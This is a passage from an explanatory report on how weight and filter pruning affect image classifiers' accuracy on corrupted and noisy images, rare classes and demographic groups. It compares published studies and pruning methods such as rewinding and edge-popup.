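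Both measures count percentage points, which makes them stricter on corrupted images, where error rates are higher. Suppose pruning raised every error rate by 5% of its value. A clean error of 8.0% would become 8.4%, within the tolerance, while a corrupted error of 25% would become 26.25%, well over it. The prune potential would fall even though the relative increase in error was the same. This can't fully explain the real results. At its clean limit, the weight-pruned ResNet20 made slightly fewer mistakes on clean images than its parent did, so a proportional change would have made it slightly better on corrupted images too.

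### How far the limit falls

Liebenwein and colleagues calculated the prune potential separately for each corruption at severity 3, the middle of the scale. The table shows the average across corruptions and the result for the worst corruption, for both weight thresholding and filter thresholding. The first six networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the next two on ImageNet. DeeplabV3, trained on Pascal VOC, labels each pixel rather than the whole image.

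| Network | Weights: clean | Weights: corruption average | Weights: worst corruption | Filters: clean | Filters: corruption average | Filters: worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% | 65.0% | 55.3% | 0% |
| ResNet56 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% | 86.6% | 64.8% | 0% |
| ResNet110 | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0% | 88.1% | 68.5% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 66.3% | 0% |
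| DenseNet22 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% | 47.4% | 58.2% | 9.6% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.7% | 36.6% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% | 13.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% | 53.1% | 33.5% | 0% |
| DeeplabV3 | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The differences look larger when measured by the weights that remain rather than the weights removed. A pruned VGG16 can match its parent on clean images with only 2% of the original weights, but it needs 19% on average to match it on corrupted ones, almost ten times as many. DeeplabV3 has the largest drop, and its task, finding where things are in an image, is also the closest to what a robot or a car needs from a camera.

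SiPP, which ranks weights by their effect on sample images, didn't help much. The ResNet20's pruning limit still fell from 86.4% to 70.4% and the VGG16's from 98.0% to 80.7%, nearly the same as with plain weight thresholding.

The filter-pruning figures are less reliable than the weight-pruning ones. The table above gives clean-data limits for filter thresholding of 65% for the ResNet20 and 85% for the VGG16, but a separate summary in the same paper gives 52% and 61%. The figures may differ because one summary averages the accuracies of several runs before finding the limit, while the other finds each run's limit and averages those. The 24-point gap for the VGG16 is larger than the 19 points it appears to lose under corruption. The weight-pruning figures for these two networks agree closely between the two summaries.

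The excess error follows a similar pattern and doesn't depend on a cut-off. For the ResNet20, the extra excess error rose with the prune ratio and reached about 2 points for weight pruning and 3 for filter pruning, so the most heavily pruned networks made two or three more mistakes per hundred corrupted images than their clean results would suggest. The results also varied more between runs at high prune ratios, which made the damage harder to predict. Liebenwein and colleagues fitted a straight line to the extra excess error for each network, and for most of them the line sloped clearly upward.

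### Noise does most of the damage

The average prune potential of 66.7% is not a safe prune ratio for a ResNet20 on corrupted images, because the prune potential varies widely between corruptions. On JPEG-compressed images, accuracy changed with the prune ratio almost exactly as it did on clean images. On images with Gaussian or speckle noise, pruned networks were noticeably less accurate than the parent at every prune ratio. The prune potential for Gaussian, impulse and shot noise was zero or almost zero.

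These three corruptions could account for nearly all of the drop. If three of the 15 standard corruptions had a prune potential of 0% and the other twelve kept the clean value of 84.9%, the average would be 67.9%, close to the measured 66.7%. The real values don't split this neatly, but for this network it is probably more accurate to say that pruning harms accuracy on noisy images than on corrupted images in general. A phone app that receives compressed photographs and a drone that films at dusk would need quite different pruning limits.

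A separate test with the mild uniform noise from the previous section gave a similar result. The ResNet20's prune potential started near its clean value and fell quickly to 0% as the noise increased. On ImageNet, the ResNet18's prune potential varied even more across corruptions than that of the CIFAR-10 networks, especially with filter pruning.

### The networks that held up

Under weight pruning, WRN16-8's average limit fell only from 98.0% to 95.7%, its limit on the worst corruption was still 90%, and uniform noise had no visible effect. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that noise spreads out across the network's wide layers and has less chance to grow because there are few layers. With filter thresholding, the average limit fell by about 10 points, and the limit on the worst corruption was only 37%, with large differences between runs.

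ResNet101 is a weaker exception. Its extra excess error showed little connection with the prune ratio, and its average limit under weight pruning fell by only 5 points. But on at least one corruption its prune potential was 0%, meaning that every pruned version did worse than the parent by more than the tolerance. The clean limit of 81.6% is also probably too low, because the researchers stopped pruning their ImageNet networks at around 80–90% to save computation, and at 81.6% this one was still 0.7 points more accurate than its parent. If its clean limit is 90%, the drop is 13 points instead of 5.

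Filter-pruned DenseNet22, by contrast, could be pruned further on corrupted images than on clean ones before its accuracy fell. Its limit was 47.4% on clean images and 58.2% on the corruption average, and PFP gave a similar rise, from 51.8% to 59.6%. The spread between runs was about 5 points, so the rise is probably real, but it is not much larger than the spread. An engineer who followed the clean limit for this network would have been too cautious, at least on average.

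A few other cases only appear to be exceptions. Filter thresholding could remove only 13.7% of ResNet18's weights even on clean images, so corruption could not lower that figure by much. DeeplabV3's extra excess error under filter thresholding was negative, which would normally mean that pruning helped. Liebenwein and colleagues dismiss this as spurious because the pruned network already failed on clean images. It therefore had less accuracy to lose when the images were corrupted.

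### How a close copy can lose accuracy

The pruned networks in the previous section agreed with their parents more often than a separately trained network did. Yet they lose accuracy on noisy images, while the separately trained network, on average, doesn't.

The explanation is that agreement counts all changed answers, while accuracy depends on the balance between harmful flips and repairs. Suppose a parent classifies 750 of 1,000 noisy images correctly:

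| | Separately trained network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flips | 120 | 100 |
| Repairs | 120 | 70 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 60 | 30 |
| Agreement with the parent | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 72% |

The pruned network agrees with its parent more often than a separately trained network does, but it is less accurate. When two networks are trained in the same way from different random starts, neither has an advantage, so on average the second should correct as many of the first's errors as it adds. This balance need not hold between a parent and its pruned version.

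On noisy images, pruning can lose more correct answers than it gains because noise leaves more images with small margins, where pruning's small changes to the scores can change the answer. If the parent is right on 60 of 100 such images and pruning changes half its answers at random, the pruned network loses 30 correct answers and gains at most 20. This explanation is plausible and fits the results, but it is unmeasured because Liebenwein and colleagues didn't count the correct answers lost and gained on corrupted images.

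### Could the measurements exaggerate the drop?

The worst-corruption figures deserve some suspicion, because the worst of many measurements is usually partly bad luck. Suppose pruning did no harm, but on each corruption the parent had a 10% chance of beating all its pruned versions by more than half a point through luck. With 15 independent corruptions, the chance of this happening at least once would be 79%, and the worst-case prune potential would then be 0%. Real corruptions aren't independent (a network that copes well with Gaussian noise usually copes well with shot noise), so the true chance would be lower, but luck could still produce a 0% result.

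Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained an unpruned ResNet-18 three times from different random starts. Its accuracy varied by about 0.03 points on clean CIFAR-10 images but by about 0.46 points on CIFAR-10-C, even after averaging over 19 corruptions and five severities. A tolerance of half a point is therefore much larger than the random variation on clean images, but roughly equal to it on corrupted ones.

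Over three runs, DenseNet22's prune potential on its worst corruption averaged 24.9%, with a standard deviation of 35.2 percentage points. These figures fit two runs at 0% and one at about 75%. So the same design, trained and pruned in the same way, could lose about three quarters of its weights in one run before its accuracy fell on any corruption, but in the other two it could lose none without its accuracy falling on at least one.

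Random variation also lowers the average prune potential more than it raises it. If the parent happens to be unusually good on one corruption, the prune potential can drop from 85% to 0%, but if the parent happens to be unusually bad, it can rise only a few points before further pruning makes accuracy collapse.

Luck doesn't explain everything, however. The worst case was 0% in all three runs for the ResNet20, ResNet110 and VGG16, and the ResNet20's lowest limits were all for noise rather than a random mix of corruptions. The extra excess error, which avoids the problem of picking the worst corruption by averaging over them, also rose with the prune ratio in most networks. The zeros in the table don't necessarily mean that any pruning is harmful, but the drop on noisy images is probably real.

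Retraining is a more difficult problem, because each further cut in the prune-and-retrain loop comes with another full round of training on clean images. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the extra training and not from the missing weights. Zhang's experiment on clean images, described in the previous section, shows that this is a serious possibility. His vision transformer was 83.7% accurate before pruning, and two more passes of training without pruning reduced that to 81.6%. Versions with 30% and 50% of their weights removed scored 81.7% and 81.6% after the same training. All three scores are more than half a point below the original parent's, so with a half-point tolerance the prune potential at those ratios would appear to be 0%, but it is at least 50% when the retrained control is the baseline.

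Liebenwein and colleagues compared their pruned networks with a separately trained network, but not with a parent that had gone through the same rounds of retraining without pruning. Testing such a parent on CIFAR-10-C would be an easy way to determine how much of the lost accuracy comes from pruning rather than retraining. The finished network is less accurate on noisy images either way, but an engineer would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

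### Do the spare weights protect the network?

Liebenwein and colleagues conclude that weights which are redundant for test accuracy may still matter when the data shifts. They conjecture that the "excess" capacity of a large network helps it handle unforeseen inputs. They argue partly from implicit regularization, the tendency of ordinary training to find solutions that work well on new data even when the network is large enough to memorise its training set. Earlier research linked more weights to stronger implicit regularization, so pruning might weaken it.

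If this is right, the limit should fall less for networks with more spare capacity. The evidence is mixed. ResNet101's average limit under weight pruning fell much less than ResNet18's, and the wide WRN16-8's barely changed. But ResNet110's fell about 18 points, as much as ResNet20's and more than ResNet56's. VGG16's fell 17 points, although its clean limit of 98% suggests a great deal of spare capacity.

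Pruning makes a network sparser, meaning that more of the possible connections between its units are missing, and it also reduces the total number of weights. Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness* by keeping the number of weights fixed. They made each network wider and removed connections at random before training, so that a wide, sparse network had as many weights as a narrow one with no connections missing. They tested a one-layer network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on corrupted versions of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the networks became wider and sparser, accuracy on corrupted images first rose, then fell only at extreme levels of sparsity. They infer that compressed networks lose robustness because they have fewer weights, not because they are sparse.

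This only partly supports the spare-capacity reading. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose and fell together in these experiments, so they show only that a network needs enough weights to be accurate, not that it needs more for corrupted images than for clean ones. Most of the networks were also missing weights from the start, so there was no parent to compare them with. When Timpl and colleagues instead removed the smallest weights after training, without retraining, accuracy fell sooner.

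A simpler version of the idea is that classifying corrupted images is a harder task, and harder tasks need more weights. Kumar's tiny networks for handwritten digits fit this pattern. A network that told zeros from ones could lose 99% of its weights with no noticeable effect, while one that told fours from nines lost a little accuracy. But Kumar compared different tasks on clean digits, not clean and corrupted versions of the same task.

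The strongest evidence against the spare-capacity reading comes from networks that never had the spare weights. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, started with some of the connections missing and let training repeatedly drop weak connections and grow new ones. These networks matched or slightly beat ordinary ones on corrupted images:

| Network and test set | Share of weights missing | Ordinary training | Three sparse training methods |
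|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10-C | 40% | 73.32% | 73.32–73.64% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100-C | 40% | 51.65% | 51.78–52.56% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-C | 10% | 38.38% | 38.64–38.72% |
| DeiT, ImageNet-C | 10% | 54.68% | 54.73–55.15% |

The gains are small, and several are within the range of random variation. But the sparse networks did best on noise, where the pruned networks of Liebenwein and colleagues did worst. Wu and colleagues found that their sparse networks relied less on fine detail, which is mostly what noise damages. So a network can lack a good share of its weights and still handle noise, at least if it is sparse from the start of training. On CIFAR-100-C the gains generally extended to networks with about 70% of their weights missing, but we can infer little from these results about networks that have had 85% or 98% of their weights pruned.

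When Liebenwein and colleagues included some of the corruptions in the training images, a ResNet20 could lose about 85% of its weights with almost no drop in its average pruning limit on the other corruptions. A small network can therefore be robust, so the extra weights aren't strictly necessary. This makes their claim about capacity harder to defend than a narrower one: when a network has trained only on clean images, some of the weights that seem redundant on the clean test help it with noisy images, and retraining on clean images alone doesn't make up for losing them.

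### Later experiments and newer architectures

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) disagree most directly in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. They pruned trained VGG and ResNet classifiers for CIFAR-10 by weight size, by filter size and with a method that removes whole channels, then retrained them. They report that pruning did not reduce accuracy on corrupted images and often improved it.

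Some of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. Mitra and colleagues average accuracy over all corruptions and severities, so a gain on fog can offset a loss on Gaussian noise, whereas Liebenwein and colleagues look for a pruning limit on each corruption separately. Pruning also improved accuracy on clean images in the later study, and a network that is more accurate in general will usually be more accurate on corrupted images too. Averaging can't explain all of the conflict, because the extra excess error is also based on an average over corruptions, and it still rose for most of the networks in the earlier study. Differences in retraining probably matter too, and without a shared set of networks it's hard to say which study better predicts how a new network will behave.

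In 2026, Ueno and colleagues found the original pattern again with a newer training recipe and a more accurate network. They gradually pruned ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers during training and compared several rules for choosing which weights to remove. One rule, Hessian-Aware Pruning, estimates how sensitive the training loss is to each weight. After it had removed 90% of the weights, the CIFAR-10 network was 0.4 points less accurate than an unpruned one on clean images, so it would pass the half-point test, but it was 2.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10-C. The extra excess error was therefore about 2 points, close to what Liebenwein and colleagues measured for weight pruning five years earlier.

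The loss wasn't inevitable. Ueno and colleagues' own method, which a later section on pruning methods takes up, also removed 90% of the weights. It matched the unpruned network on clean CIFAR-10 images and lost only 0.45 points on corrupted ones, about as much as two training runs might differ by chance. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same method lost 0.1 points on clean images and 1.4 on corrupted ones, so a gap remained on the harder task. (The comparison in all these cases is with an unpruned network trained by a similar recipe, which may not be the pruned network's own parent.)

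Their results also show that excess error is useful only alongside the accuracies it comes from. A third method, AdaSAP, removed 90% of the weights from a CIFAR-100 network and reduced its clean accuracy by 18.5 points and its corrupted accuracy by 15.7. The extra excess error is −2.9 points, which on its own would make this the most robust pruned network in the comparison, but it is the least accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

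The evidence for vision transformers is thinner and inconclusive. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed whole layers from several pretrained models and trained only a new final classifier for each of 12 datasets. On the two datasets meant to test a change of domain, most pruned versions of two of the models, DINOv2 and SwinV2, were more accurate than the unpruned ones. But a new classifier trained for each dataset can adapt to the shift, while a camera system operating in fog for the first time has had no such training. A change of domain also differs from noise or blur.

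*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) comes closer to a corruption test. It uses a single method to prune two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and tests them on 17 sets of distorted images. The smaller models were generally more stable under pruning than the larger ones. If spare capacity protected networks from pruning, the larger models should have been more stable, but four models are too few to separate the effect of size from their other differences. An engineer who plans to prune a transformer for outdoor use can't take a safe pruning ratio from the ResNet results and has to measure the limit on that model for each type of corruption.

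## Which inputs a pruned network treats differently from its parent

Pruning shifts a network's scores on almost every image but changes the predicted label on only some. In most of those cases, the parent's scores for its top two labels were already close. Labels often change at a higher rate for rare classes and small demographic groups.

### Narrow margins

Write *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the parent's scores for its first and second choices on an image, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the pruned network's scores for the same two classes. The second choice overtakes the first when

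$$(f_1 - g_1) + (g_2 - f_2) > f_1 - f_2$$

The left side is what the first choice loses plus what the second choice gains. The right side is the parent's margin. (A third class can overtake too, but it has further to go.)

Suppose pruning takes 0.05 from the first choice on every image and gives it to the second, a total shift of 0.10. Here is what happens to a picture of a truck and a picture of a half-hidden cat:

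| Image | Parent's scores | Margin | Pruned network's scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, clear weather | truck 0.90, car 0.06 | 0.84 | truck 0.85, car 0.11 | stays "truck" |
| Half-hidden cat | cat 0.48, dog 0.42 | 0.06 | cat 0.43, dog 0.47 | flips to "dog" |
| The same truck in fog | truck 0.52, car 0.44 | 0.08 | truck 0.47, car 0.49 | flips to "car" |

The parent still classifies the truck correctly in fog, but its margin has fallen from 0.84 to 0.08, so the same shift in scores from pruning that made no difference in clear weather now changes the answer. Real pruning shifts the scores by different amounts on different images, and corruption can increase the shift as well as reduce the margin.

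The most direct evidence for this mechanism on shifted data comes from quantized networks. In a study of 42 shifted test sets, Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate inputs on which a quantized model and its original disagreed from an equal number on which they agreed, using a single measure of uncertainty. Of the measures they tried, the margin worked best. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random disagreement above a random agreement, ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. (*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports 0.72 to 0.99 for a compressed text encoder.) At 0.63 the margin is a poor guide, so the amount by which quantization shifts the outputs must also vary a good deal between inputs.

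### Pruning identified exemplars

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Sara Hooker's team compared pruned and unpruned networks on individual images rather than by overall scores. For each of three datasets, they trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 more at each prune ratio, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They then found the most common label that each group of 30 gave every test image. They called an image a pruning identified exemplar if the pruned and unpruned groups' most common labels differed, which can be checked without knowing the correct label.

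The datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the networks sorted into blond and not blond.

| Prune ratio | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet exemplars (of 50,000) | CIFAR-10 exemplars (of 10,000) | CelebA exemplars (of about 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 | 114 | 555 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 | 144 | 638 |
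| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 | 137 | 990 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 | 216 | 3,229 |

Some of these exemplars probably have nothing to do with pruning. The team also tested unpruned networks with weights rounded to 16-bit numbers, which lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, and still found 2,019 ImageNet exemplars, more than at 30% pruning. Some classes would also show a difference without pruning. The team tested whether each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall average, using a threshold that about 50 classes would cross by chance. At 30% pruning, 68 classes crossed it, compared with 58 for the rounded networks. At 90% pruning, 637 did, too many to explain by chance. Comparing two sets of 30 unpruned networks would properly measure how many exemplars and classes differ without pruning.

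Exemplars are hard even for unpruned networks. An unpruned ImageNet network correctly labelled 76.8% of all test images, but only 39.8% of the exemplars found at 90% pruning and 26.2% of those found at 30%. The margin mechanism predicts this pattern, since light pruning should change the labels of only the images with the narrowest margins and heavier pruning should also affect images with wider ones, but the team didn't measure margins.

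To find out what makes these images hard, the team showed 85 volunteers 1,230 ImageNet images, about half of them exemplars, without revealing which were which.

| Volunteers' description | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Several very similar classes to choose from | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Abstract version of the object, such as a painting | 5.8% | 3.4% |
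| Corrupted image | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Many exemplars are pictures where a second label is nearly as good as the first, such as a canoe with a paddle in it, or a crab that could belong to either of two species. Some of these label changes do no harm, so the count of exemplars overstates the damage. Surprisingly, corrupted images were no more common among the exemplars than among other images, but the "corrupted" category includes black-and-white photographs and pictures with text over them as well as blurred ones.

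Training images show much the same pattern. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) found that the training examples whose loss changed most after pruning were atypical of their labels, while the least affected were clear, standard examples. In language models, *As easy as PIE* (2025) found that the examples on which pruned and unpruned models disagree were concentrated among the training examples that most influence how well the model generalizes.

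### Corrupted and unusual photographs

Hooker's team found that pruning cut accuracy by 40%, in relative terms, on one corruption at a prune ratio of 90%. Other researchers often quote this as a fall of up to 40% on some corruptions. The paper's main text identifies the corruption as shot noise, but its full results show that it was impulse noise.

| Test images | Unpruned accuracy | 90% pruned accuracy | Fall in points | Relative fall |
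|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 | 5% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 | 40% |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 30.8% | 13.0 | 30% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 32.9% | 12.6 | 28% |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 31.8% | 5.4 | 14% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 50.4% | 5.9 | 10% |
| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 60.6% | 5.2 | 8% |
| Elastic stretching | 57.1% | 52.8% | 4.3 | 7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.89% | 0.36% | 0.5 | 60% |

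Clean accuracy also fell by 4.1 points, and accuracy on the nine corruptions that weren't noise fell by 4.0 to 6.0 points. Beyond the clean loss, pruning therefore added at most 2 points of error on those nine, compared with 8 to 13 points on the three kinds of noise. Liebenwein and colleagues also found the added error concentrated on noise when they tested much smaller networks.

The unpruned networks were less accurate on zoom blur than on impulse noise, so their margins on zoom-blurred images were probably at least as narrow. Yet pruning lowered accuracy by three times as many points on impulse noise. Narrow margins alone therefore don't explain the larger drops on noisy images, and noise probably also makes pruning shift the scores further.

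ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unedited photographs chosen because networks fail on them. The 60% fall in accuracy on this set is a drop from about 67 correct answers to about 27. The unpruned networks already got almost every photograph wrong, so the set is little use for measuring how much accuracy is lost through pruning.

### Populations and pairs

Each pruned network in this study started from its own random weights rather than from one of the unpruned networks. The study therefore compares a typical pruned network with a typical unpruned one. This averages out random differences between training runs, but it doesn't show how often a parent and its pruned version disagree.

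Suppose 20 of 30 parents label an image "crab" and 10 label it "lobster", and 20 of their pruned versions also label it "crab" and 10 "lobster". The image isn't an exemplar because the most common label hasn't changed, yet as many as 20 of the 30 parents could disagree with their own pruned versions. If the split instead moves from 16–14 to 14–16, the image is an exemplar, although perhaps only two parents disagree with their pruned versions.

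### Rare classes and small groups

In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain why pruning should hurt small groups most. If *d* is the distance between the weights before and after pruning, the rise in group *a*'s loss is at most

$$R_a \le G_a\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, C_a\, d^2 + \text{terms in } d^3$$

*G*ₐ is the size of the gradient of the group's average loss, or how steeply that loss changes as the weights move. *C*ₐ is the largest curvature of that loss. Both tend to be larger for small groups.

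Training stops at weights where the gradients of all the groups cancel out. With groups of 900 and 100 images, this requires the smaller group's average gradient to be nine times as large as the larger group's. The curvature of a group's loss depends partly on its images' margins. For a two-class network that gives one class a probability *p*, the curvature includes a factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an image on the decision boundary and about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. Pruning therefore tends to raise the loss more for a group whose images mostly have narrow margins.

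Tran and colleagues checked this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with a ResNet-18 that classifies ethnicity. As the prune ratio increased, accuracy held steady or rose on White faces, which made up 42% of the images, but fell sharply on the smallest group, which made up 7%. The formula explains the direction of these changes better than their size, because it gives an upper bound and relies on an approximation that works best for small changes to the weights, and removing 90% of them is a large change.

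*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) measured errors by sex and age on the CelebA task. Like the exemplar study, it compared separately trained networks. At 95% pruning, overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly called people blond rose by 49.5% for men and 101.9% for older men, compared with 6.3% for people not labelled male. Blond men appeared in 0.85% of the training images, and blond people not labelled male appeared in 14%.

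These relative increases start from very low rates. For older men, the error rate rose from 1.1% to about 2.3%. The opposite mistake, failing to recognise blond hair, was far more common, and pruning increased it more for people not labelled male (from 19% to about 27%) than for men (from 63% to about 68%). Which group pruning hurts more therefore depends on which mistake matters in practice.

Pruning can also make accuracy more uneven across classes when all classes are the same size. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared each of 30 CIFAR-10 networks with its own pruned version. For each class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its recall (the share of that class's images it labels correctly), then divided the difference by the overall accuracy. They then fitted a line relating the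 values after pruning to those before. A slope above 1 means the gaps between classes have widened.

| Prune ratio | Accuracy after pruning | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.7% | 0.93 |
| 75% | 89.3% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.06 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 1.24 |
| 98% | 78.7% | 1.79 |

Suppose a parent is 90% accurate overall but recognises only 80% of cats, a relative gap of 11%. At a prune ratio of 98%, the slope implies a gap of about 20%, so the pruned network would recognise about 63% of cats. If the relative gap had stayed the same, it would recognise 70%. Moderate pruning instead made accuracy slightly more even across classes.

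Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also found little harm from moderate pruning, though they counted much higher prune ratios as moderate. They measured bias amplification, the extent to which a network exaggerates links in the data, such as between being young and having a certain hairstyle. On CelebA, they removed 90–95% of a ResNet18's weights without a significant increase in bias, and average accuracy rose slightly. Bias increased for some attributes at prune ratios of 95% to 99.5%.

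The conflict with the earlier CelebA study may come from how the two groups trained and pruned their networks. Iofinova and colleagues trained for longer, ranked weights for pruning across the whole network instead of within each layer, and usually trained one network to predict all 40 CelebA attributes. Networks trained to predict a single attribute, as in the earlier study, were more biased even before pruning. The two studies also define bias differently, so both could be right about the networks they tested.

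Iofinova and colleagues link the increase in bias to uncertain predictions, which they define as scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In a two-class task, these are the predictions with a margin below 0.8. Using only the unpruned network, they could identify the images most at risk, so an engineer can look for vulnerable groups before pruning.

### Medical images and speech

Rare diseases are a hard test for pruning because some have very few training images. In one chest X-ray collection, 44,625 training images are labeled "no finding" and only 88 show pneumomediastinum, air trapped in the middle of the chest. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks on this collection and pruned each one by removing its smallest weights. Average performance held up until they had removed about 65% of the weights, but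 the rarer a disease was, the sooner and further performance on it tended to fall.

Holste and colleagues also looked for exemplars, which they defined as the 5% of X-rays where the average predictions of the unpruned and 90% pruned networks ranked the diseases most differently. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common among exemplars as among other X-rays. Six radiologists rated the exemplars as lower in quality and harder to diagnose, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The pruned networks weren't retrained, and they were pruned well past the point where average performance drops, so a hospital would be unlikely to use them.

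In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues extended the test to skin lesions, a second architecture and four pruning methods. Performance on rarer classes generally fell earlier and further under every method. SNIP, which ranks weights by their estimated effect on the training loss, protected these classes best. But Khalid and colleagues applied SNIP before training the networks on the medical task, while they pruned by weight size after that training and did not retrain. SNIP's advantage could therefore come from training the remaining weights after pruning. The rarest classes also have few test images (55 for one), so their individual results are uncertain.

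In speech recognition, pruning can harm one group while the average improves. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from Whisper, a speech model whose output they fed to a language model, and retrained the small component that connects the two. Removing two of the 32 layers in the largest version reduced the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%. The rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, the only significant increase for any group.

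After eight layers were removed, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, and the gap between them had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio between the two rates hardly changed, because both had roughly doubled. The result with two layers removed is a clearer warning, because a developer who checked only the average error rate would have approved the smaller model, but that result comes from a single training run.

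Kolluri and colleagues trained on Common Voice recordings and measured these gaps on a different collection, Fair-Speech, so their test also involves a natural distribution shift. On Common Voice's own test recordings, the gaps between accents persisted but didn't clearly widen. The shift might explain the difference, but so might the way speakers were grouped, which was by ethnicity on Fair-Speech and by accent on Common Voice.

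## Why some pruning methods lower robustness and others raise it

How much accuracy a network loses on corrupted images depends partly on the pruning method. Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that Liebenwein and colleagues and Hooker's team got negative results because they used unsuitable methods or networks with too little spare capacity. They produced 750 pruned networks by applying six methods to five network designs, removing 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the weights, and repeating each combination five times. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning lowered accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Two rewinding methods, and two that select weights inside an untrained network, mostly matched or beat an unpruned network.

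### Six ways to remove the same share of weights

All six methods remove single weights and can take more from some layers than from others.

- **Fine-tuning.** Train the full network for 160 passes over the data. Delete the smallest weights in one cut, then train the rest for 40 more passes at the lowest learning rate.
- **Gradual pruning.** Delete the smallest weights in many small steps during a single training run. The schedule is steep at first, so seven eighths of the deletions are done halfway through the pruning period.
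- **Weight rewinding.** Train to the end and delete the smallest 20% of the weights. Reset the survivors to the values they had after about 12 passes, train again, and repeat. Ten rounds remove about 90% of the weights and 13 remove about 95%.
- **Learning-rate rewinding.** Follow the same rounds, but let the survivors keep their trained values and restart only the learning-rate schedule.
- **Edge-popup.** Give the network random weights and never change them. Use the training images only to learn which weights to keep.
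- **Biprop.** Search an untrained network in the same way, but also reduce each weight to one of two values.

Weight rewinding comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork (a "winning ticket") that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone. Edge-popup and biprop are based on a stronger version, in which the subnetwork already works without any training of its weights.

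Here are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on corrupted ones. The unpruned network scored 95.1% and 73.7%.

| Method | 80% pruned | 90% pruned | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.6 / 73.6 | 94.1 / 71.5 | 93.4 / 68.0 |
| Gradual pruning | 94.3 / 73.0 | 94.0 / 72.9 | 93.9 / 73.0 |
| Weight rewinding | 94.9 / 74.4 | 95.2 / 74.3 | 95.1 / 74.3 |
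| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6 / 75.7 | 95.6 / 76.1 | 95.7 / 75.6 |
| Edge-popup | 94.4 / 74.4 | 94.1 / 76.0 | 92.7 / 73.4 |
| Biprop | 94.1 / 74.3 | 93.6 / 74.6 | 92.1 / 73.4 |

Fine-tuning shows the pattern that Liebenwein and colleagues warned about. At 95% pruning, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on clean images and 5.7 on corrupted ones. Gradual pruning lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on clean images and only 0.7 on corrupted ones, so it did not particularly harm this network's robustness. Learning-rate rewinding improved accuracy on both kinds of image at every pruning ratio. Edge-popup at 90% pruning gained 2.3 points on corrupted images but lost a point on clean ones, so a general improvement in accuracy can't explain its gain in robustness.

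Each method's gains vary by type of corruption, which the averages don't show. At 90% sparsity, learning-rate rewinding gained about six points on images blurred as if by frosted glass, but only one point on Gaussian noise, where the unpruned network scored 46.5%. Edge-popup gained about 14 points on Gaussian noise and lost two on frosted-glass blur. The better choice between them therefore depends on which of these corruptions the network is likely to encounter in use.

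Binary weights are not the cause of the edge-popup gains, or at least not the only one. Diffenderfer and colleagues also ran edge-popup on random weights stored at full precision, and the pruned networks were still more accurate on corrupted data than the unpruned network, though the gains were largest with binary weights. They say they don't know why some methods work and others don't.

### The Fourier test

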